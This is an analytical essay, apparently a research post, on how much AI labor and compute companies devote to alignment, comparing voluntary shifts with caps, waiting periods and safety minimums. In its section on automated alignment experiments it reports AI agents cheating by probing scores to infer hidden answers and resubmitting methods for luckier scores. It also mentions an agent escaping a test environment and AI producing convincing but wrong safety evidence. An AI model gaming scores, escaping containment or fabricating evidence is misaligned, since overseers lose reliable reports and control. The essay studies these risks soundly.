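The prediction that companies will act once the danger is great enough is hard to refute, because someone can always say the danger isn't great enough yet. It is easier to test if each reason for expecting a shift comes with its own prediction.

| Reason to expect a shift | What would support it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers fear losing control | The safety share of AI labor rises as systems become more dangerous, before any law requires it | The share stays flat or falls |
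| Evidence is harder to dismiss | Extra safety compute stays in place months after an incident | Companies patch the failure and return to the old split |
| Customers want aligned agents | Companies also fund alignment research on models they don't sell | Alignment spending covers only faults that customers notice |
| Staff can leave or protest | Companies change how they divide compute after staff object | Staff resign and the division stays the same |
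| AI labor ends the shortage of researchers | Safety gets a larger share of AI labor than of human researchers | Safety gets the same share of both, or less of AI labor |
| Rivals copy good practices | Rivals match a costly increase in another company's safety share | Rivals copy only cheap practices |

The size of a shift also matters. Anthropic's estimate for July 2026, that 6 percent of research compute goes to safety, is a possible baseline. A rise to 8 or 10 percent would be weak evidence, since even a close race allows a small increase. A rise to 30 percent without any legal requirement would be hard to explain unless the voluntary view was largely right. A delayed training run would support that view only if the company used the freed chips for safety work.

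Amodei now wants legislation, which suggests he doesn't expect the race to the top to be enough on its own. If Anthropic's safety share is still about 6 percent several months after the company crosses its own threshold for AI-driven progress, it will be much harder to argue that it is too early for a shift.

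## The case that a small share of AI labor would be enough

If safety work still gets about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute a year from now, people who expect a voluntary shift toward alignment will probably have been wrong, but the plan to have AI do alignment research could still work. One reader of *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* replied to Dickens that a company may not need to make that shift. Suppose it devotes 5 percent of its resources to alignment today and the same share when its AI systems match human researchers. Each new generation of AI makes alignment harder and more important, but it also makes the safety team more capable, so the team might keep pace.

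A company with the equivalent of 1,000 researchers might have 50 of them on safety. If AI multiplied its research labor by a hundred and safety's share stayed the same, safety would get the equivalent of 5,000 researchers. That is many times the few hundred people who, on Olson's rough estimate, do safety work at the leading companies today. But capabilities research would get the other 95,000, so the argument depends on how hard it is to align AI systems compared with making them more capable, as the reader acknowledges. The reader also expects that a larger share would keep improving the odds, and that pausing for even a few years at roughly human-level AI would help enormously, but thinks such a pause is unlikely.

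### Why extra labor might help safety more

Safety research may gain more from extra labor than capabilities research does, partly because safety labor is scarce today. The reader also points out that researchers could in principle do much of the safety work as pure theory, without experiments. Alignment might even have a solution that carries over to every later system, whereas capabilities research looks more like an endless search for better algorithms.

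There is some evidence that capabilities research depends heavily on compute. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers who considered a future with abundant AI labor said the main constraint would be the time it takes to run experiments. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so much more labor would not bring enormous speedups.

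*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily labor can replace compute in AI research, and gets conflicting results from two models. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, extra labor achieves little unless compute grows with it. If the alternative model is right, a large increase in AI labor would do little for capabilities research, and any field that doesn't need huge experiments would progress faster by comparison.

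It is less clear that alignment research is such a field, since much of it also consists of training and testing models. Researchers can do much of this work on small models with little compute, but they eventually have to test a technique on the strongest model, which takes the same kind of compute that capabilities teams want.

### What a larger share would buy

A toy model shows how much safety's share of AI labor might matter. In the model, monthly progress in a field is proportional to its labor raised to a power k, which is less than 1 because people or AI systems working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. At k = 0.5, a field needs four times the labor to go twice as fast. The value of k is the same for safety and capabilities. If a company raises safety's share from 5 to 50 percent while total AI labor stays fixed, safety labor grows tenfold and capabilities labor falls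 by almost half. In the table, 1 means no change.

| k | Safety progress | Capability progress | Safety progress per unit of capability progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 1.4 | 0.91 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.82 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.73 | 4.4 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.68 | 5.9 |

The last column matters most if the window closes when AI systems reach a certain level of capability rather than on a certain date. At k = 0.5, the company does 3.2 times as much safety research a month, and because its capabilities research has slowed, a window that would have lasted a year lasts about sixteen and a half months. Together, these account for the factor of 4.4. A rival that doesn't slow down could still close the window after a year.

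Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a median k of 0.3 for research on AI software, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6. It gets the median by multiplying 0.6, an allowance for duplicated effort, by 0.5, the share of progress it attributes to labor rather than experiment compute. Forethought knows of no good evidence for the duplication factor of 0.6. Cotra used a square root, which corresponds to a k of 0.5, when she estimated how much AI had increased research labor at Anthropic. All these figures concern capabilities research, and nobody knows how well they carry over to alignment.

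Still, if k is anywhere in this range, giving safety half of all AI labor helps much less than it sounds. At k = 0.5, raising safety's share from 5 percent to half changes the outcome only if alignment needs between one and 4.4 times as much progress, relative to capabilities, as 5 percent would produce. If it needs less, 5 percent is already enough, and if it needs more, even half is too little. A very small share also looks less disastrous. Cotra's guess of 0.1 percent is a fiftieth of 5 percent, but it would produce about a seventh as much safety progress at k = 0.5 and almost a third as much at k = 0.3.

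The same diminishing returns also mean that a large shift of labor to alignment would slow the company less, which weakens the case for settling for a small one. At k = 0.5, the company gives up nearly half of its capabilities labor but loses only 27 percent of its pace, as long as it keeps the same chips for capabilities experiments. At that pace, a three-month lead would last about eleven months.

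A safety team would gain more if it got chips for experiments as well as AI workers. In Forethought's formula, ten times as much of both makes research about four times as fast, while ten times the labor alone makes it twice as fast. The formula Tadepalli used has no penalty for duplicated effort, so ten times as much of both makes research ten times as fast. The case for a small share is therefore more convincing for AI labor than for compute.

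The value of k is also likely to fall as a workforce grows. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares imaginary companies of different sizes, and its assumptions are roughly equivalent to a k of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. If that is about right, a larger share of labor would help a safety team of 50 people a lot, but a team of 50,000 AI workers much less. Once AI labor is abundant, even 5 percent of it may be enough that adding more would help little.

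The result also depends on the assumption that safety and capabilities have the same k. If they do, multiplying all AI labor by a hundred speeds up both fields equally, so a constant share for safety preserves the present balance. If k were 0.5 for safety and 0.3 for capabilities, the same share would speed up safety research tenfold and capabilities research about fourfold. The reader's point about labor and compute amounts to a claim that the values differ in this way. If the values were reversed, safety would fall behind by a factor of about 2.5.

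### Why extra time may be worth more

In the toy model, doubling the length of the window doubles the alignment research done in it, while doubling the safety labor increases that research by only 41 percent at k = 0.5 and 23 percent at k = 0.3. At k = 0.3, a company that spends 5 percent of its AI labor on safety for two years does about as much alignment research as one that spends 50 percent for one year. At k = 0.5, the company spending 5 percent would need a little over three years to do as much.

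This probably overstates the value of time somewhat, since researchers use up their easiest ideas first and the second year may yield less than the first. But some research can't be hurried. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a field can productively use only so many researchers at any moment. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs side by side but don't make each run finish sooner. AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

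Copies of one AI system share the same blind spots, which makes it harder to use many of them productively. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. But copies can start with identical knowledge and share code and results instantly, so he expects automation to greatly raise the ceiling on useful labor at first. He is writing about research in general, and says that how fast the ceiling rises has barely been studied. If 5 percent of a company's AI labor already reached the ceiling in alignment, raising the share to 50 percent would achieve nothing until someone found a way to use the extra labor.

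Moving labor out of capabilities research is a poor way to gain time, however. To halve its rate of capability progress by cutting labor alone, a company would have to cut its capabilities labor to a quarter if k = 0.5, or to a tenth if k = 0.3. Cutting the chips used for experiments as well would work better. A pause in capabilities research would lengthen the window for as long as it lasted, at least if rivals paused too. A compute cap or a pause could therefore do more for alignment by delaying the next system than by freeing AI workers for safety.

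In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without a formula. He thinks automated alignment research matters because it can be fast enough to relieve some of the pressure to hold capabilities back. But he considers it extremely dangerous to rush through a huge amount of it during an intelligence explosion, and writes that "extra time remains extremely valuable". He also considers a lack of compute, staff or leadership attention a serious way for the plan to fail, and his only answer is that developers must provide them.

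### What AI researchers have done when there is a score

In the toy model, an AI worker on alignment is equivalent to one on capabilities. Experiments in 2026 suggest that AI labor can be very productive in alignment research when a computer can score the results.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their combined work took 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

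Not all of the results carried over to other settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another that worked on mathematics failed on coding. When the team tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they implemented the idea badly, but also note that the agents tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models.

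The researchers' agents also duplicated effort, much as the toy model assumes. Agents that chose their own directions soon converged on a few ideas. When the researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, the group improved faster and finished with a higher score, which suggests that good management can raise k.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. Its agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattering agreement with users, and compliance with harmful requests. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt used one chip for about half an hour, so 150 attempts would need about 75 chip-hours of training. The agents could not copy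 the behavior of a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. Models trained with them also did better than the untrained models on tests the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In an early trial closer to real use, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that version scored close to the released model on the ten failures, though these scores are weak evidence of its alignment in other respects.

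Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents found a better method for all seven failures that the researchers tried to address, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

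These results support the small-share view. If a few dollars of AI labor can do a day's work on a measurable alignment problem, 5 percent of a large company's AI labor could go through such problems very quickly. The company might run out of well-defined problems before it ran out of AI labor. Wen and colleagues already think the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing the tests.

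The tests have to be good, because the agents cheated. In the weak-to-strong experiment, some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. The researchers had not foreseen this or the agents' other tricks. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs in which they detected cheating, such as submitting the same method again in the hope of a luckier score.

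### What people still have to judge

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In the first, someone only has to check whether a number went up. In the second, ordinary science, experts ask whether an experiment is interesting and whether a hypothesis fits the data. The third, conceptual research, is the hardest to judge, and people can evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, as in philosophy. Capabilities research includes a lot of the first kind. Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating that part, but some of it is conceptual.

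He hopes that automated experiments would help with the conceptual part. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help them catch the mistakes. AI systems could run many such studies. If this works, a small amount of trustworthy AI labor on measurable problems could make the rest of the AI labor more useful.

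Capabilities research is easier to check, as Kokotajlo points out, and this also helps AI systems learn to do it faster. Greenblatt explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* that companies can train AI systems on small versions of the real tasks, such as getting a tiny model to learn faster, and that a researcher trying to double a model's learning speed can tell when the work is halfway there. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suspects that capabilities research is easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. Capabilities research eventually shows up in revenue, and a company can try again after a failed attempt, but neither is true of alignment research on a system that could take control.

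A 5 percent share of AI workers may therefore provide less than 5 percent of useful labor. If each AI worker were a quarter as useful on alignment as on capabilities, safety progress at k = 0.5 would be half as fast as the toy model implies.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a worse problem than slow progress. It argues that AI systems could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence of safety even if they weren't trying to sabotage the research. Researchers can't safely test whether a very powerful system is aligned by releasing it and seeing what it does, so they have to judge from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Those judgments are often wrong, and systems trained to win human approval will tend to make precisely the mistakes that reviewers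 miss.

More labor can make this worse. Reviewers who have to rush through a huge volume of AI research are more likely to miss errors, and much of the research may share the same flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system is safe. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. If all ten relied on one assumption with a 20 percent chance of being false, that chance would be at least one in five. A company that raised the share of its AI labor spent on alignment from 5 to 50 percent could get a hundred papers instead of ten and learn nothing more about that assumption.

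Some evidence suggests that this kind of work stays slow. The researcher David Demitri Africa points to Google DeepMind's work on debate, which progressed slowly even with very strong teams and access to automation. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides of a question to help a judge reach the right answer. The problems included AI juries whose members were too alike and a lack of tests for measuring improvement. When Anthropic announced the results on the ten alignment failures, it called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

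Human help also seems to matter most on tasks that don't yet have a score. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create new tests for AI systems and found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. That fits the finding that human ideas added nothing once Chen and colleagues had supplied the tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents were not good enough at locating where another agent had cheated, so companies can't yet hand the checking over to AI.

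If people must check the results, their time limits the speed of the project. Suppose a project takes ten months of work that AI can do and one month of human judgment. Even with unlimited AI labor it would take a month, so AI could make it at most eleven times as fast, whether safety had 5 percent of the AI labor or all of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same bottleneck in AI research generally. A company in this position would gain more by moving some of its best human researchers to safety than by giving the safety team more AI labor.

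This limit may not apply everywhere. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, by a safety researcher who thinks the field mainly lacks good ideas, still suggests that better tools alone could speed up progress three to five times. Moderately capable agents can take over the tasks that take up much of a researcher's attention between having an idea and finding out whether it works.

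### Whether the problem grows faster than the team

Greenblatt's median guess is that full automation of AI research would produce four or five years' worth of AI progress in a single year. With equal values of k and a constant safety share, alignment research would also advance by four or five years' worth of work in that year. But each further step in capability may need more alignment work than the last. Bowkis and colleagues expect this because a more capable system has more ways to misbehave, so there is more to test for, and because people find its research harder to check. If five years of capability progress created ten years of alignment work at today's pace, a constant share would leave half undone.

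The recent past offers a rough test of whether alignment can keep up with about its present share of research labor. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This is one observer's impression, and people did most of the work over that period. But if it is right, AI labor that sped up alignment and capabilities research equally would also speed up the widening of the gap between how aligned models are and how aligned they need to be.

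## The case that only shared rules would move AI labor to safety

If alignment falls behind while safety gets roughly its current share of AI labor, developers can give alignment more labor, more time or both. More labor for alignment usually means less for capabilities, and more time means slower progress, so a company that acts alone gives up part of its lead. People who favor shared rules think developers would give alignment the extra labor or time if their rivals had to do the same, but that few will otherwise.

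In the invented fleet of 100,000 chips, the developer uses 70,000 for research, including 10,000 for safety. If it gives safety a third of its research chips, safety work gets about 23,300, capabilities research falls from 60,000 to about 46,700, and software progress drops to 78 percent of its old rate. A rival that changes nothing closes a one-month lead in four and a half months. If the rival makes the same change, the developer keeps its lead, and both companies have more than twice as many chips on safety as before.

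Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the general problem: everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company does best by racing whatever the others do, so even companies that had agreed to slow down would cheat unless someone enforced the agreement. But if the companies fear a disaster enough, each would rather slow down as long as it knows the others are doing so, and it might be enough for them to be able to check on each other. Anthropic describes itself as being in this second situation. In June 2026 it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner", according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

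### What developers have said they would accept

*Pacing the Frontier* cited the "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country. The employees who signed it wanted the world to have the option of buying time, but thought the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to do so. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, and told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", Axios reported.

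In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the first, Anthropic would act alone, by giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic was thus ready to act alone on the step that would slow it down least, but wanted others to join it in the remaining two.

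Amodei would use the extra time for alignment work. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His November essay outlined legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, undergo outside tests and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside the company. The law would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pace progress more generally. His outline did not include a minimum share for safety work.

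In OpenAI's own proposal of November 30, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would be left behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

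This is fairly weak evidence that the companies would accept a larger safety share. A company that offers to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until everyone else accepts. OpenAI's pause in September is slightly better evidence. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for a time after an agent escaped from a test environment. It said the pause had "a real competitive cost", which supports the claim that acting alone puts a company at a disadvantage, but OpenAI did act alone, at least for a while.

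The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks a single company could do a lot more. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a plan in which a leading developer stops capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and restarts the research if its rivals don't follow. The developer can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone. Irving also doubts that promising to pause if others do is an easier first step, because the company would have to judge whether its rivals had met the condition from ambiguous evidence, which companies don't usually act on.

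A developer with a one-month lead could stop completely for about a month before a rival caught up. That might be long enough to find out whether anyone else would stop, though probably too short to pass a law.

### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule for moving AI labor to safety is to require that safety get a minimum share. In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 percent of its research compute in July 2026, less than a fifth of the proposed share. The comparison is rough, because the proposal applies to whole budgets rather than compute alone and counts ethical use as well as safety.

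A minimum share gives companies a reason to relabel capabilities research as safety. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, suggests a way around this. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety work that they publish, including code and results, with few exceptions. Auditors would check whether a company had published the work, rather than decide whether each experiment was really about safety. A company that used this compute to advance capabilities would have to share the results with its rivals.

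A compute cap limits capabilities research directly and lets the company decide how to use its remaining chips. Dean and Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, count any work that improves capabilities toward the cap, even if it also helps safety. This makes it harder to relabel capabilities research as safety research, but it would discourage some useful alignment research, since teaching a model to do what its users intend often makes it a better product.

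They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. An intelligence explosion is the rapid acceleration that could follow once AI automates AI research. They call the estimate rough and say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

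Even such a severe cap would cause a delay of only about a year, because the developer's fleet keeps growing. Gan's model assumes that a developer's compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a developer that had to cut capabilities research from 66 to 15 percent of its compute would have its old number of capabilities chips back in about thirteen months, when its fleet would be 4.4 times as large. From then on it would stay about thirteen months behind where it would have been without the cap. This rough check suggests that a fixed cap causes one delay of limited length, and that a longer delay would require lowering the cap every few months.

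Amodei proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version.

The estimated delays from a waiting period are modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both medians are very uncertain, and he assumes, generously by his own account, that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model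 of AI progress to estimate that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. They explain that the delay is short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Four months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would provide.

A longer wait would do more. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would also delay when an AI system could sabotage research or align the next system to itself, and it would give people nine months to examine a model before it did any AI research. A compute cap would do neither, because a company could still use its newest model on whatever chips it had left for capabilities research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, still rate caps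 as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally want both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more lasting benefits.

The fourth kind of rule requires a developer to show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. OpenAI's November proposal works this way. According to Constantin, the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

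Such a rule needs a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). But companies differ in how they divide words into tokens, the pieces of text a model reads. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. A naive limit on perplexity per token would therefore stop Anthropic at a lower level of ability than OpenAI. Companies could correct for this, such as by scoring whole passages, but they would still have to agree on what counts as an adequate safeguard. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models, but he expects judgments about risk to be contested and prefers compute caps for now.

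Lifland and colleagues want governments to eventually limit risk directly, for example by requiring each company to keep its existential risk below 1 percent a month. That limit would still allow each company a risk of about 11 percent over a year.

Applied to the invented fleet, the rules have very different effects on safety work:

| Rule | Capabilities chips | Customer chips | Safety chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
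| None | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| One-third of research for safety | 46,700 | 30,000 | 23,300 |
| Minimums of 70% for customers and 25% for published safety work | At most 5,000 | At least 70,000 | At least 25,000 |
| 15% cap on capabilities | At most 15,000 | Company decides | Company decides |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Safeguards before each threshold | Company decides, but may have to stop at a threshold | Company decides | As many as it needs to pass |

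The second row assumes that companies apply Bengio's one-third to chips and that customers keep their chips. A waiting period could help alignment even without more chips, because it would give the safety team more time. A threshold rule is the only one of these rules that lets a company go faster by doing better safety work. That gives the company a strong incentive to move AI labor to safety, but only enough to satisfy whoever judges its safeguards. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems could produce a lot of convincing but wrong evidence.

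### Where the freed compute would go

In Dean and Larsen's example, the cap frees 46 percentage points of compute from capabilities work. Of these, 32 go to customers, 7 go to classifiers that look for misuse, and 7 go to research that doesn't advance capabilities, whose share nearly triples from 4 to 11 percent. That is a larger increase than any company has promised for its AI labor, but it uses less than a sixth of the freed compute.

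Selling more AI is a sensible use of the chips, and it makes the cap easier for companies to accept. It also means that the case for a cap depends mainly on the extra time. A cap doesn't ensure that the remaining safety work is good, or that companies put their best people and models on it. If the hard part of alignment is a conceptual problem that nobody knows how to approach, the cap gives people another year to think about it.

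Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether safety compute should come from capabilities research at all. His model starts with a company that uses 50 percent of its compute for capabilities, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. At full speed, its AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. A regulator can move compute to safety but can't cut customers' services by more than a set amount, which in the main case is 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months.

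Taking the extra safety compute only from customers, and spending more of it early, reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent. Early spending helps because safety knowledge reduces all later risk. Letting the regulator slow capabilities research as well lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead, taking safety compute from customers reduces it to 14 percent.

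This apparent evidence against caps depends on how a company uses its chips. If capabilities research takes a large enough share, moving a given amount of compute away from it causes little delay, because that amount is a small part of the total. Gan puts the tipping point at about 64 percent of compute, and cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capabilities research is the better place to take compute from. However, the catastrophe figures come from assumed risks, and the model treats safety compute as reliably producing useful knowledge, which people who worry about automated alignment research dispute.

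### Rules that would take effect later

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, wants governments to prepare for pacing without committing to it yet. It finds some evidence that companies are getting close to automating AI research, but says it is much less clear how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous that would be. Slowing AI could also delay new medicines and economic growth.

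Its version of pacing therefore depends on thresholds. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move chips and staff out of that research. Those chips and staff could instead help spread the use of existing AI, or make further automation safer through research on the models or better defenses for society. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

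The rule is appealing because people who disagree about the future can all accept it. Someone who doubts that AI research will ever speed up dramatically should expect the threshold never to be crossed and the rule to impose little burden. IFP also wants any policy to be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small, and not to put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

But a conditional rule depends on noticing the danger in time. Kokotajlo warns that some failures may become obvious only when it is too late, and this applies to governments as well as companies. Spreading existing AI also counts as an acceptable use of the resources, so companies could respond to a crossed threshold by serving more customers without changing their alignment research.

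### Rivals abroad

A rule that binds every American company would still leave out Chinese ones. Axios reports that US companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, as Chinese models that anyone can download and run are closing the gap. Amodei says one reason he rejects a pause is the need to stay ahead of authoritarian states. He wants the US to seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls.

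Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US can slow down without falling behind because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Its research lead is only a few months, and China could take much of that overnight by stealing models or copying methods. He estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, enough to do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The US company could use part of that advantage for safety and still keep up.

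Suppose the Chinese company puts 66 percent of its compute into capabilities research and the US company obeys a rule that caps its share at 15 percent. The US company then has about four-fifths as much compute for capabilities as the Chinese company, and by Parrack's conversion it does research about nine-tenths as fast. With a 20 percent cap, the two would be roughly level. So even a strict cap would turn the US company's large advantage in speed into a small disadvantage. China would do better than this if it pooled its chips in one project while US companies stayed separate, an objection that Parrack considers.

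Pacing in the US might also slow China down. Chinese companies train some of their models on the output of American ones, and Lifland and colleagues note that weaker American models would give them less to learn from and less to steal.

This is a decent answer to someone who fears that a one-year delay would lose the race. It is a weaker answer for those who think alignment needs much longer. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, so the rules would probably have to cover both countries. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing.

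### Antitrust law and the charge of regulatory capture

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, may bar American companies from making such an agreement among themselves. It prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. A coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Even if a court did consider the reasons, safety might not count for much. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, as Felstead explains.

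Firm commitments, compliance checks and penalties for cheating would help make a pause work, but they also make it legally riskier because they are evidence that an agreement exists. A company that pauses alone, as Irving suggests, faces little risk under this law. Companies that each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to stop, would face less risk than companies that sign a contract with each other, but they would still face some. A shared minimum for safety spending might be easier to defend than a pause, since it doesn't directly limit what anyone develops.

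If Congress required the companies to stop at certain thresholds, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because the companies would be obeying a law, not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Antitrust law therefore counts against private agreements, and it gives companies that want to slow down together a reason to ask for legislation. Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support because of legal difficulties.

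In his September essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic's support for AI regulation has led people to accuse it of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules for its own benefit. The charge is more plausible for some of the proposals than for others. A large company can easily afford risk assessments and resident evaluators, while a small one may struggle. A percentage cap on capabilities research would keep the companies in their current ranking, since the one with the most chips would still have the most for research, and it could sell the output of the rest. A waiting period would most hold back the company with the strongest model, because it would gain the most from using that model for research.

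Anthropic could benefit from a law and still be right that companies need one. Critics of regulation also worry about how a government might use the power to decide which models companies may train. Lifland and colleagues think a limit on risk would be the best rule if a government ran it well. But because assessing risk takes so much judgment, they think it would work less well than their other proposals under an incompetent or malicious government.

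## What counts as safety work and how its share could be audited

The safety share is the fraction of a developer's AI labor, compute, staff or money that goes to safety work. A rule that set a minimum for safety work would need to define it, as would anyone judging whether Anthropic's 6 percent is high or low. A company can change its share a good deal by redefining safety work or measuring it against a different total, without reallocating any resources.

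### One company, several safety shares

Dean and Larsen's compute cap depends on companies disclosing how they use their chips. They made up an example disclosure for a company that isn't slowing down. Capabilities research takes 64 percent of its compute, research that doesn't advance capabilities takes 4 percent, and classifiers that detect misuse take another 4 percent. Serving customers takes 19 percent, and 7 percent is idle. The last 2 percent also serves customers, but the company later trains on the results, so Dean and Larsen add it to the capabilities share.

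| Counted as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-capabilities research | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research | All research compute | 6% |
| Non-capabilities research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Non-capabilities research and classifiers | Research compute plus classifiers | 11% |

All four rows describe the same chips, so the company could announce 11 percent, a critic could reply that the figure is 4 percent, and both would be correct.

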